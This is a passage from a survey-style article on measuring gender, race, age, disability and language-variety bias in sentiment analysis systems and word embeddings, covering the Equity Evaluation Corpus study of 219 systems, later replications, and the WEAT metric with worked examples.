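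To limit this risk, WinoPron's sentences were not published as plain text or sent to commercial models that might train on them. The paper still advises caution with any model trained on data from after August 2024. Its results for FLAN-T5-xxl do not settle whether the model had memorised Winogender. The model scored almost as high on WinoPron's subject pronouns (96.7) as on Winogender overall (97.5), but WinoPron reuses nearly all of Winogender's pairs of people, and some of its sentences resemble the originals. A clearer test would compare the model's scores on Winogender with its scores on entirely new sentences of the same grammatical form and difficulty.

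## Gender and race in 219 sentiment analysis systems

Minimal pairs can also test sentiment analysis systems, which should give both sentences the same score. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) applied this test in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*. They helped to organise a research competition and had the entrants' systems score thousands of sentences that differed only in the person mentioned. Earlier studies had mostly examined one or two systems at a time.

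### Eleven templates and sixty people

Kiritchenko and Mohammad wrote eleven short templates to generate the sentences in the Equity Evaluation Corpus. Each template has a slot for a person. Seven also have a slot for an emotion word, as in "Latoya feels furious" or "The conversation with my uncle was hilarious". The other four are neutral, as in "I saw Roger in the market".

Sixty expressions can fill the person slot. Forty are first names, ten each for African American women (such as Ebony), African American men (Darnell), European American women (Katie) and European American men (Josh). The other twenty form ten pairs, including "she" and "he", "this woman" and "this man", and "my mom" and "my dad". The names come from a 2017 study of word embeddings. *Mapping the Multilingual Margins* (Câmara, Taneja and colleagues, 2022) says that study took them from a psychological test of implicit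 racial bias.

The emotion words express anger, fear, joy or sadness. For each emotion, Kiritchenko and Mohammad took five words for a state of mind ("furious", "annoyed") and five for a situation ("outrageous", "vexing") from Roget's Thesaurus. Each template with an emotion word uses only one type, so it has 20 possible emotion words and yields 60 × 20 = 1,200 sentences. The seven emotion templates and four neutral templates, which yield 60 sentences each, produce 7 × 1,200 + 4 × 60 = 8,640 sentences in total.

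Some of the emotion words fit their category loosely, such as "discouraged", which counts as a fear word. This matters little because both sentences in a pair contain the same emotion word.

### A test set "of unknown origin"

The competition was SemEval-2018 Task 1, "Affect in Tweets". Its organisers supplied tweets with human ratings, and the entrants trained systems to predict such ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Kiritchenko and Mohammad analysed five of the competition's tasks. Four covered the intensity of anger, fear, joy and sadness, and the fifth covered valence, or how positive the writer's state of mind was. Fifty teams made 219 submissions across the five tasks, so a team that entered all five counts as five "systems".

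Each entrant had to score two sets of texts with the same final system. The first contained ordinary tweets and determined the ranking. The second was the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which the organisers described only as a test set of unknown origin. Entrants learned its purpose after the competition, so they could not tune their systems to pass the bias test.

However, the sentences differ from the tweets the systems had learned to score. In the competition, the systems had to score the state of mind of the person who wrote the tweet, while "My daughter feels devastated" describes someone else's. Tweets are also usually longer and messier, so the systems might respond differently to a name or a family word in ordinary use.

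### From one pair to a test result

Suppose a system gives "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking" a sadness score of 0.64 and the same sentence with "my dad" a score of 0.61. (The scores are invented.) The difference, female minus male, is

$$\Delta = 0.64 - 0.61 = 0.03.$$

First names have no natural partners, so Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared the average score for the 20 female names with the average for the 20 male names. Each combination of template and emotion word therefore gives ten comparisons from the paired phrases and one from the names. There are 7 × 20 = 140 combinations with an emotion word and four neutral templates, which makes

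$$11 \times (140 + 4) = 1{,}584$$

gender comparisons per system. Phrases such as "my mom" do not indicate race, so the race test uses only the names. It compares the average for the 20 African American names with the average for the 20 European American ones, once for each of the 144 combinations.

A paired t-test then checks whether the average difference is further from zero than chance would explain:

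$$t = \frac{\bar{\Delta}}{s_\Delta / \sqrt{n}},$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average difference, $s_\Delta$ is the standard deviation of the differences and *n* is the number of comparisons. Testing 219 submissions for both gender and race requires 438 tests. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about 22 of them would give a false alarm even if no system were biased. Kiritchenko and Mohammad therefore divided the threshold by 438, which gives about 0.00011 and keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5 percent.

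A system can cross this strict threshold with a very small average difference. With 1,584 comparisons, the average needs to be only about a tenth of the standard deviation of the differences. If the standard deviation is 0.02, an average of 0.002 is enough.

The t-test also assumes that the comparisons are independent, but they repeat the same words. "Mom" replaces "dad" in 144 of the 1,584 gender comparisons, and every race comparison uses the same 40 names. A significant result is strong evidence that a system scores these particular words differently, but weaker evidence that it does so for words for women and men, or names of Black and white Americans, in general.

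The corpus can show that a system treats matched sentences unequally, but not that it makes larger errors for one group, because the corpus has no correct intensity scores. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the label gives only a sentence's emotion category. The system in the example is more accurate about the mother if readers would rate the heartbreaking conversation at 0.70, but more accurate about the father if they would rate it at 0.55. Kiritchenko and Mohammad also did not examine whether the systems were less accurate on tweets written by women or by African Americans.

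### Results by emotion

The table shows how many submissions gave significantly higher scores to one group.

| Task | Submissions | No gender difference | Higher for women | Higher for men | No race difference | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 12 | 21 | 13 | 11 | 28 | 7 |
| Fear | 46 | 11 | 12 | 23 | 5 | 29 | 12 |
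| Joy | 45 | 12 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| Sadness | 46 | 12 | 18 | 16 | 6 | 35 | 5 |
| Valence | 36 | 5 | 22 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 29 |

Kiritchenko and Mohammad report that 75 to 86 percent of submissions, depending on the task, consistently gave one gender higher scores, though the counts give 73 to 86 percent. Anger, joy and valence scores were more often higher for women, and fear scores were more often higher for men. Sadness was almost evenly divided. They connect these results with the stereotypes that women are more emotional and that situations involving men are more frightening. The first stereotype fits the results for joy and anger better than those for sadness.

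Race differences appeared in 186 of the 219 submissions, compared with 167 for gender, and were more consistent in direction. On anger, fear and sadness, 92 of 138 submissions gave higher scores to sentences with African American names, and only 24 gave higher scores to those with European American names. On joy and valence, 59 of 81 gave higher scores to sentences with European American names, and 11 to those with African American names. This pattern matches a common stereotype that associates African Americans with more negative and less positive emotion.

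These counts overstate the independent evidence. All entrants in a task had the same training tweets, many used the same word lists, and a single team could enter several tasks. A bias in one shared resource could appear in dozens of submissions.

Accurate systems showed these differences too. Among the five highest-ranked systems on each emotion task, three showed no significant gender difference on anger, one on joy and one on sadness. For race, one of the top five showed no significant difference on anger and one on fear, while all five showed a significant difference on each of the other tasks.

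Most of the submissions with no significant difference ranked low on the ordinary tweets, and many of them scored the paired sentences differently. On the anger task, 12 submissions had no significant gender difference. On average, they scored women 0.042 higher in the pairs where women scored higher, and 0.043 lower in the pairs where women scored lower. For the 21 submissions that gave women significantly higher scores, these differences were 0.019 and 0.014. The first group's differences were therefore larger, but they cancelled out. A few very poor systems may have inflated that group's averages. The lowest-ranked system on the emotion tasks produced gender differences across the whole possible range, from −1 to 1.

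### Whether differences under 0.03 matter

Among the submissions with a significant gender difference, the average differences were below 0.03, or 3 percent of the scale. Even this overstates the overall tilt, because each average covers only the pairs in which the difference went one way. Take the 21 anger submissions that favoured women. If women had the higher score in 60 percent of the pairs, the overall difference would be

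$$0.6 \times 0.019 - 0.4 \times 0.014 \approx 0.006.$$

The race differences are numerically smaller still, with the largest average for any group of significant submissions at 0.012, but they are not comparable with the gender differences. The race comparisons average over 20 names, which smooths out the effect of any one name, whereas most of the gender comparisons use a single pair of phrases.

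Individual pairs could differ much more. Kiritchenko and Mohammad give 0.34 as the largest difference, which must leave out the lowest-ranked system.

The average differences in the competition are smaller than the smallest difference in sentiment on which people reliably agree. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) measured that threshold in *Capturing Reliable Fine-Grained Sentiment Associations by Crowdsourcing and Best–Worst Scaling*. They showed people four words or phrases at a time and asked which was the most positive and which the most negative. They scored each term by how often people chose it as the most positive minus how often they chose it as the most negative. People reliably agreed which of two terms was more positive only when the scores differed by at least 0.069 to 0.087 on a scale from −1 to 1, equivalent to about 0.035 to 0.044 on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison is rough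 because it sets ratings of words and phrases against predictions for sentences.

Computers can act on differences that people would not notice. Suppose a company forwards every message with an anger score of at least 0.70 to a manager, and the scores of 10,000 messages are spread evenly between 0.50 and 0.90. Lowering every score by 0.02 would move 500 messages below the cut-off, so they would no longer reach a manager. The rest would be handled as before.

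Small differences can also matter when scores are averaged. *Beneath the Tip of the Iceberg* (Poria, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020) describes how businesses and governments use sentiment analysis to learn what people think of products and political agendas. Suppose an analyst compares 10,000 posts about a female politician with 10,000 about a male one, and the scores in each set have a standard deviation of 0.2. Random errors would largely cancel out, but a consistent shift of 0.006 between the sets would remain. It would be statistically significant, and the analyst could mistake it for a difference in public opinion.

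For other uses, the shift is too small to matter. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) measured the sentiment of CV summaries that language models wrote for applicants with different names. Average scores for the race and gender groups differed by less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, which the study calls negligible even though it was statistically detectable. The effect of a shift depends on how close the decisions are and how many texts the user averages.

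The differences could be larger or smaller in longer texts. Kiritchenko and Mohammad point out that they changed only one word, whereas a real text may contain several gendered words. But a real text also contains more words of other kinds. In a system that averages word vectors, changing one word shifts the average only a fifth as much in a 20-word tweet as in a four-word sentence.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad also tested the neutral sentences separately. The significant gender differences tended to be larger than in the full corpus, so the two concluded that gendered words can have more influence when a sentence contains no emotion word. The evidence for this is weak. The neutral sentences allow only 44 comparisons per system, so a difference has to be larger to be significant, and averaging only the 29 submissions with significant differences raises the average. Across all submissions, the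 differences were almost the same as in the full corpus. On the anger task, for example, the average difference in pairs where women scored higher was 0.024 for neutral sentences and 0.023 for the full corpus.

### What the word-count baseline suggests

Kiritchenko and Mohammad could not determine where the differences came from because they lacked details of the resources each team had used. Many systems combined the training tweets with lexicons (lists of words with sentiment or emotion scores) and sentence embeddings learned from other text, and any of these three could have contributed.

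The organisers' own baseline was a support vector machine, a standard learning method, whose only input was the words in each tweet. It used no embeddings, lexicons or other outside resources, so any difference in its scores had to come from the training tweets.

On race, the baseline mostly showed the opposite pattern to the other submissions. It gave higher anger, fear and sadness scores to sentences with European American names, and higher valence scores to those with African American names. It matched the majority only on joy, giving higher scores to sentences with European American names. On gender, it matched the majority on fear (higher for men) and valence (higher for women) but not on anger.

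If the training tweets alone push scores in one direction and most systems move in the other, something the teams added may have reversed the effect. Pretrained embeddings are a plausible candidate because they allow a system to react to names that it never saw in training. Take a simple system that averages the vectors of a sentence's *n* words and multiplies the result by learned weights *w*. Replacing "Katie" with "Latoya" changes its score by

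$$\frac{w \cdot (v_{\text{Latoya}} - v_{\text{Katie}})}{n},$$

where each *v* is a word's vector. The weights reflect which directions in the embedding distinguish angry tweets from calm ones. If the text used to train the embedding mentioned "Latoya" more often near words for conflict, the name's vector may lie further in the angry direction. The system would then raise the anger score even if neither name appeared in the training tweets.

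This explanation remains unproven, partly because the baseline does not reliably reflect what the tweets contain. A word-count model learns nothing about names missing from its training data, so its race difference depends on which of the 40 names appeared there. A few tweets about someone called Jack or Jasmine could determine the direction of that difference.

The size of the baseline's race difference is also unclear. Kiritchenko and Mohammad call it small and report a spread of less than 0.002 between its largest and smallest differences. But if a word-count model adds up fixed weights, changing the names shifts every sentence's score by the same amount, so the spread would be close to zero even if the shift were large.

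The submissions also differed from the baseline in their learning methods, features and data. Kiritchenko and Mohammad note that different combinations of methods and resources can strengthen, reverse or hide a bias in the training data. A neural network might find patterns that a word-count model misses in the same tweets. If outside resources did reverse the effect, the cause could be a lexicon rather than an embedding, much as a table of noun counts caused bias in the older coreference systems. Separating these explanations requires experiments that change only the embedding.

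### Later models on the same sentences

Câmara and colleagues came closer to such a comparison by training five models on tweets from the same competition. One used weighted word counts, and another averaged fastText vectors. The other three used BERT, a multilingual version of BERT, and XLM-RoBERTa, which is also multilingual. The researchers left these three encoders unchanged and trained only a small network on top of each.

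On the original English corpus, the word-count and fastText models showed no significant race or gender effect for any of the four emotions, whereas all three encoders showed at least one. Since the training tweets were the same, this supports the idea that pretrained representations can introduce such differences. But fastText vectors are pretrained too, so pretraining does not always have this effect.

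The encoders' results also differed in direction from the 2018 results. All three gave lower fear and sadness scores to sentences about Black people, whereas most of the competition entries had given them higher scores. All three predicted more fear for women, whereas the entries had more often predicted more for men. Câmara and colleagues also found that each encoder gave Black women lower anger scores than the separate effects of race and gender would predict, the opposite of the "angry Black woman" stereotype. If pretrained resources caused the 2018 pattern, then other pretrained resources can produce a different one.

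Small language models also differ in which racial group they score higher. Kumar, Urlana and colleagues (2025), in *No LLM is Free From Bias*, asked four models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters to rate the emotion in each sentence from 1 to 100. All four gave women marginally higher scores. The table shows the average score for African American names minus the average for European American names.

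| Model | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | −4.30 | 1.28 | −1.71 |
| Phi-3.5 | 1.52 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.66 | −1.48 | −0.17 |
| Llama, 8B | 1.77 | 0.11 | −3.47 |

African American names had the higher score in six of the twelve cases. The largest gap, TinyLlama's −4.30 for anger, comes mostly from the word "displeasing", for which the model's average scores were 43.93 and 80.20. Without that word, the gap would be about −0.75.

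Differences between the two lists of names may also reflect factors other than race, such as age and popularity. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had six language models fill blanks in sentences by choosing between two first names. Across 300,000 responses, a name's gender influenced the choice most, followed by the age group associated with it, its popularity and then race. The Equity Evaluation Corpus does not match its names on age or popularity. Its European American list includes Nancy, Roger and Frank, which may suggest older people than Jamel or Shaniqua do, and "frank" is also an ordinary adjective. A cleaner test of race would use names that are equally common, suggest people of the same age and have no other meaning.

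## Sentiment: tracing the cause, and other attributes and languages

The competition results could not separate the effect of embeddings from that of other resources, but Robyn Speer had already isolated it in a 2017 demonstration. Speer, who works on ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge, built a small sentiment classifier from standard parts, then replaced only its word vectors.

### Changing only the word vectors

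ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying* describes the steps. Speer began with GloVe vectors, which hold 300 numbers for each of about 1.9 million words and come from the text of web pages. The training examples were single words from published lists of positive and negative words. Speer trained a logistic regression classifier on 90 percent of them, and it labelled 95 percent of the remaining words correctly. The score of a word with vector *v* is the logarithm of the odds that the word is positive:

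$$s(v) = \log\frac{P(\text{positive})}{P(\text{negative})} = w \cdot v + b.$$

A sentence's score is the average of its words' scores. The lists rate opinion words, so a person's name gets its score from where its vector lies relative to those words. Speer tried some neutral sentences:

| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| Let's go get Italian food | 2.04 |
| Let's go get Chinese food | 1.41 |
| Let's go get Mexican food | 0.39 |
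| My name is Emily | 2.23 |
| My name is Heather | 1.40 |
| My name is Yvette | 0.98 |
| My name is Shaniqua | −0.47 |

Averaging over words makes the differences between the names look smaller than they are. The sentences about Emily and Shaniqua share three of their four words, so a difference of 2.70 between the sentences means a difference of 10.8 between the names. That is about the same as the difference between "world-famous" (6.9) and "fragile" (−4.0).

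Speer then scored 153 first names typical of white, Black, Hispanic, or Arab and Muslim people. The groups' scores overlapped. "Alya", from the Arab and Muslim list, scored 3.92, while "Megan" scored 2.16 and "Hank" 0.39. Speer summarised the differences with the F-statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them.

| Vectors | Accuracy on sentiment words | F-statistic for names |
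|---|---|---|
| GloVe, from web pages | 95.0% | 13.0 |
| word2vec, from news | 94.3% | 15.6 |
| ConceptNet Numberbatch | 97.5% | 3.8 |

With GloVe, a name's group accounts for 21 percent of the variation in scores. Assuming the other two sets have vectors for about as many names, the figures are roughly 24 percent for word2vec and 7 percent for Numberbatch. The word lists and the learning method stayed the same, so the differences must come from the vectors. Adding 800 neutral words to the training examples, which Speer also tried, made little difference.

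It is less clear which property of Numberbatch helped. Its makers use a method based on hard debiasing to remove some racial and gender associations from the vectors. But the vectors also differ from GloVe's in other ways, and Speer did not test a version without the debiasing. The makers check for bias with the same lists of names when they build Numberbatch, so the test was not independent. As with the competition's names, differences in popularity may also explain part of the original result.

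Some readers objected that nobody builds systems this way. In reply, ConceptNet's *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* (2017) argued that Perspective, a service for detecting abusive comments, worked on the same principle.

### Age: word lists and training tweets

Sentiment tools can treat groups differently even when they don't use embeddings. *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Díaz, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) tested 15 ready-made tools, nine of which simply look up words in a list of sentiment values. The study took 121 sentences about ageing from a community of older bloggers and replaced "old" with "young", "older" with "younger" and so on. Each tool labelled both versions as positive, neutral or negative.

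Díaz and colleagues report that the "young" sentences were 66 percent more likely to be positive. That figure is the increase in the ratio of positive to neutral labels. Their regression implies that the share of positive labels rose by less, from about 31 to 44 percent, and that the share of negative labels fell from 28 to 21 percent. The 66 percent figure also applies only to word-list tools whose developers had validated them on text other than social media. For tools that learned from labelled text, the ratio is multiplied by 1.66 × 0.59, or about 0.98, so it barely changes. When Díaz and colleagues analysed the tools one at a time, four of the 15 gave significantly more positive labels to the "young" sentences.

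They also used GloVe vectors, but only to choose words for a further test. Adding the vector for "old" to the one for "stubborn" and subtracting "young" gives "obstinate", while adding "young" and subtracting "old" gives "courageous". They did this with 500 common adjectives and ten sets of vectors. The tools rated sentences with the "younger" adjectives more positively. This is evidence that GloVe associates youth with more favourable words, but it does not show that the tools made mistakes, because "courageous" is more positive than "obstinate" whatever the person's age.

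In their last experiment, Díaz and colleagues varied the training data. They first trained a word-count classifier, which has no embedding, on over a million tweets that earlier researchers had labelled automatically from emoticons. They then trained it separately on the 13,781 tweets containing "old" or "young" and on the remaining tweets. The table compares its results on 169 pairs of sentences from the same blogs.

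| Training tweets | Probability of positive, "young" | Probability of positive, "old" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.587 | 0.520 | 0.067 |
| Only those with "old" or "young" | 0.516 | 0.449 | 0.067 |
| Only those without either word | 0.567 | 0.561 | 0.006 |

With all the tweets included, 23 more sentences counted as positive when they contained "young" than when they contained "old". Without the age-related tweets, the difference fell to two.

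The difference therefore came from the labelled tweets. A word-count classifier has no weight for a word it has never seen, so removing every tweet with "old" or "young" was almost certain to eliminate the difference. The same step could fail in a classifier that uses embeddings, just as removing gendered words from the training biographies did not stop De-Arteaga and colleagues' network from responding to "she".

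The tweets' labels could have been correct. A tweet that complains about an old phone and includes a sad face is negative, and the classifier can then apply what it learned about "old" to people. However, Díaz and colleagues got similar results with a smaller set of 1,550 tweets in which phrases such as "older people" referred to humans.

### Disability and the choice of comparison

Disability has no pair of words like "old" and "young" that can be swapped without changing a sentence's length or grammar, so the result depends more on what the tester compares. Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, took 1,000 sentences from Reddit and replaced "he" or "she" with each of 56 phrases, such as "a deaf person". They measured how much each replacement changed the score from Google's commercial sentiment model, on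 a scale from −1 to 1. They used published guidelines to separate recommended phrases from ones writers should avoid.

| Type of disability | Recommended phrases | Phrases to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Down's syndrome | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| Mobility | −0.11 | −0.03 |
| Chronic illness | −0.09 | −0.27 |
| Mental health | −0.03 | −0.15 |
| Hearing | −0.02 | −0.09 |
| None ("a person without a disability", "a normal person") | −0.05 | −0.02 |
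| Overall average | −0.04 | −0.06 |

The phrase "a person without a disability" lowered the score by 0.05, slightly more than the average recommended phrase did. Part of the effect may therefore come from replacing a pronoun with a longer description, or from the word "disability" itself. Recommended phrases lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only four of the 12 types of disability: Down's syndrome, mobility, chronic illness and cerebral palsy. The drop of 0.27 comes from "an invalid", which many readers would consider insulting, so a lower score may be reasonable for that phrase.

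Hutchinson and colleagues varied only the phrase, not the model's embedding or training labels, so their experiment cannot separate the effects of the embedding from those of the labels. To look for a likely source, they examined 4,889 online comments that mention mental illness and found that "homeless", "guns" and "drugs" were strikingly common. An embedding learned from such text would place mental illness near those subjects.

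They also had BERT complete sentences such as "A deaf person is ___" and counted how many of its top ten words were negative. The share was lowest for Down's syndrome, at 9 percent, compared with 18 percent for "a person without a disability". Yet Down's syndrome had the largest drop among the recommended phrases in the sentiment test. BERT's associations are therefore a poor predictor of Google's scores, which come from a different model.

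*Automated Ableism* (Venkit, Srinath and Wilson, 2023) found statistically significant bias against people with disabilities in all four sentiment tools it tested. One of these, VADER, uses a word list rather than embeddings, so embeddings cannot be the only cause of the bias.

### Pretraining in one language or many

Experiments in other languages separated the effects of pretraining from those of labelled data. In *Bias Beyond English*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues (2023) worked with native speakers to adapt the templates from the 219-system study to Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and German. Literal translation would not have worked because, for example, German articles change with gender and grammatical case, and some Spanish emotion words need a different verb.

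They trained models to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews, from 1 to 5, and measured bias as the average score for men or the majority group minus the average for women or the minority. A gap of 0.12 stars, which is 3 percent of the range, could mean that 12 in every 100 sentences lose one star, or that 3 in every 100 fall from five stars to one.

In all the languages, including English, a word-count classifier had larger gaps than a BERT model pretrained in that language. Its changes were also more extreme, and in German, switching to a minority group often turned a very positive rating into a very negative one. Câmara and colleagues found the opposite with English tweets, where the word-count model showed no significant effect and the pretrained encoders did. The results may differ because words such as "Turk" are rare in product reviews, so a few reviews can determine their weights.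 Pretraining gives a model other evidence about those words, which can reduce or increase bias depending on what the labelled data lack.

Developers often have few labelled reviews in a language, so they take a multilingual model and train it on English reviews instead. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023), in *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, compared three systems to see what this does to the gap:

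| System | Language of pretraining | Language of labelled reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Monolingual | the language tested | the language tested |
| Multilingual | many | the language tested |
| Transferred | many | English |

The first two systems differ in their pretrained representation, and the last two in their labelled data. The transferred system usually had a larger gap than the monolingual one. Multilingual pretraining caused most of the change in gender bias in Japanese, German, Spanish and English, and in racial bias in German. The English reviews caused most of the change in gender bias in Chinese and in bias against migrants in Spanish. Their effect may be partly due to quantity, because the transferred system trained on about ten times as many reviews as the others.

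The effect of multilingual pretraining on gender bias seems to depend on a language's grammar. It increased bias in English, Chinese and Japanese, which have little or no grammatical gender, and reduced it in Spanish and German, where articles and adjectives change with gender. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had predicted this pattern, reasoning that a shared representation mixes the gender signals of its languages. Five languages are too few to rule out other explanations.

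Gender gaps went in both directions, but no system favoured a racial or migrant minority on average. The comparison may exaggerate this result. The German and Japanese tests mostly compare a named minority with an unmarked person, such as "the Turk" with "him", to keep the sentences natural. Hutchinson and colleagues' result for "a person without a disability" suggests that replacing a pronoun with a description can lower a score by itself. The size of this effect can't be measured here because the tests contain no neutral description.

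The average gap can also hide how far individual ratings move. In Chinese, the monolingual and transferred systems had similar average gender gaps, but the monolingual system mostly changed its rating by one star, while the transferred one often jumped between the extremes. Gaps also varied considerably between training runs that were equally accurate on ordinary reviews, so a company that checks one trained model cannot assume the next version will behave the same way. To account for this variation, the researchers trained each model five times and took a majority vote.

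Many companies use distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. The distilled models usually had smaller gaps and lost only about one point of F1. But distilling the transferred system increased gender bias in German, Spanish and Chinese.

### Language models as test writers

The template sentences are short and repetitive, and a model may behave differently on more varied text. Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues (2025) used language models to write the tests in *BTC-SAM*. The user supplies only a type of bias and the groups to compare. The language model lists stereotypes about each group, writes sentences that involve them, and produces a matching version for every other group. It then rewrites the sentences with different words, grammar or subjects. With GPT-3.5, this method produced 5,898 test cases. Their sentences averaged 22 words, compared with seven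 in the Equity Evaluation Corpus.

A model fails a case if its label changes between any two groups or its score changes by more than 0.2. The table shows failure rates for 14 popular sentiment models and for three small language models used as sentiment classifiers.

| Attribute (number of groups) | 14 sentiment models, average | Phi-3-mini | Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-R1, distilled to 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
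| Gender (2) | 11.2% | 2.7% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Age (3) | 11.0% | 10.2% | 4.4% | 5.8% |
| Nationality (5) | 14.4% | 11.6% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| Religion (4) | 17.0% | 13.6% | 10.2% | 7.2% |
| Sexual orientation (4) | 17.2% | 19.2% | 21.8% | 9.6% |
| Disability (4) | 20.5% | 2.8% | 5.6% | 10.4% |

(The averages come from the published results for each model. The paper's own summary gives 5.8 percent for gender, which does not match them.)

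The language models were much less sensitive to gender than the average sentiment model, but two of them were more sensitive to sexual orientation. The rates for different attributes are not directly comparable, because a case with four groups has six pairs that could differ, while a case with two groups has one. Also, six of the 14 sentiment models were built for financial text or for naming emotions.

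Rewriting sentences exposed differences that the original wording missed. One sentence about someone who "immersed himself/herself in coding" got the same result for both genders, but a version beginning "Immersed in coding, he/she effortlessly created" got different results. On average, a model failed about 118 of the original cases, and the rewritten ones revealed about 58 more failures. However, there were nearly five times as many rewritten cases as original ones, so some additional failures would be likely even if the new wording were no better at revealing bias.

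The generated pairs are also less strictly controlled than template pairs. In one published example, a blind student makes "tactile" paintings and an autistic student makes "vibrant" ones, so a difference in score may come from the adjective. Automatic filtering and manual checks removed 2,248 faulty cases, but not this pair. Like template tests, these tests measure changes in output rather than errors.

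### Who gets more wrong scores

To compare errors, researchers need texts by or about different groups and a correct label for each. Online reviews provide both, because the writer also gives a rating. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Using Contextually Aligned Online Reviews to Measure LLMs' Performance Disparities*, collected hotel reviews in Mandarin from Booking.com. They matched each review by a user from Taiwan with one by a user from mainland China for the same hotel, with a similar rating and length, which gave 22,918 pairs. Six language models then predicted each rating from 1 to 10. These are the results when the review appeared as a single paragraph:

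| Model | Exact rating correct, Taiwan | Exact rating correct, mainland | Mean squared error, Taiwan | Mean squared error, mainland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.2% | 25.0% | 3.32 | 2.77 |
| Llama 3, 405B | 30.4% | 32.8% | 3.70 | 3.03 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 30.5% | 32.3% | 2.49 | 2.15 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 19.3% | 19.8% | 2.67 | 2.49 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 14.5% | 15.0% | 4.14 | 3.62 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 17.4% | 18.2% | 3.71 | 3.21 |

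All six 2024 models did worse on the Taiwanese reviews than on the mainland ones, although the accuracy differences for the smallest Llama and the larger Gemma were not significant. Taking square roots gives GPT-4o a typical error of about 1.8 points for Taiwanese reviews and 1.7 for mainland ones. GPT-4o's accuracy gap narrowed from 2.8 to 1.6 points when the prompt kept the review's title, praise and complaints separate.

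Tang and colleagues checked several other explanations. The Taiwanese reviews were written no worse than the mainland ones, and native speakers judged that the Taiwanese text matched its ratings slightly better. But when ten people tried to guess the ratings, most also did better on the mainland reviews, so those ratings may be easier to guess. Translating the Taiwanese reviews into mainland Mandarin raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 0.8 points, less than a third of the gap. The language variety may therefore explain part of the gap, with the rest due to what the reviewers wrote about or how they used the rating scale.

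Srirag, Painter and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on varieties of English in *Experiences from Creating a Benchmark for Sentiment Classification for Varieties of English*. They used Google reviews from Australia, India and Britain, and found that the performance of three BERT-based models depended on the variety and on how the reviews were selected and labelled.

The gaps can be much larger in emotion detection. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) compared tweets with many features of African American English to tweets with few. The correct labels for the first group came only from African Americans who speak the dialect. SpanEmo, a widely used emotion model, wrongly detected anger in 25 percent of non-angry tweets in general American English and 60 percent of those in African American English. GPT and BERT-based models also had false positive rates more than twice as high for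 African American English.

The choice of annotators matters because people unfamiliar with the dialect might have mistaken some of its expressions for anger, and a model that made the same mistakes would then have appeared accurate. The study covers only 875 tweets, though, and because they are not matched pairs, differences in topic may account for some of the gap.

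## Whether bias measured in an embedding predicts bias in the application

The stereotypes in BERT's sentence completions poorly predicted which disabilities lowered Google's sentiment scores, but that comparison involved two different models. A better test compares an intrinsic measure of bias, computed on the embedding alone, with an extrinsic measure, computed on the predictions of an application built on the same embedding. Intrinsic measures take less work because they don't require training an application or labeling test data. But they help in choosing or repairing an embedding only if lower scores accompany smaller gaps between groups in the application.

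### The Word Embedding Association Test

In the Implicit Association Test, psychologists compare how quickly people pair words from different categories. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted the idea to embeddings, and *Science* published their paper in 2017. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses two equally long lists of target words, *X* and *Y*, such as occupations held mostly by men and occupations held mostly by women. It also uses two lists of attribute words, *A* and *B*, such as male and female words. The association of a target word *w* is its average cosine with the words in *A* minus its average cosine with the words in *B*:

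$$s(w, A, B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\cos(w,b).$$

The effect size *d* compares the average associations of the two target lists and divides the difference by the standard deviation across all the target words:

$$d = \frac{\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} s(x,A,B) - \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y} s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w,A,B)}.$$

Suppose an embedding gives these invented cosines:

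| | he | him | she | her | Association |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| surgeon | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| engineer | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| nurse | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| librarian | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

The averages are 0.15 for the first two occupations and −0.15 for the last two, a difference of 0.30. The standard deviation of the four associations is 0.158, so *d* is 1.9, close to the maximum of 2. A permutation test checks whether chance could explain the difference by dividing the words into two equal lists in every possible way. Four words allow six divisions, and only the real one gives a difference as large as 0.30. The p-value is therefore one in six, which is not significant, so real tests need longer lists.

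Dividing by the standard deviation means *d* does not reflect how strong the associations are. If a debiasing method shrank all four associations to a tenth of their size, *d* would still be 1.9. If both lists leaned equally toward "he", *d* would be zero.

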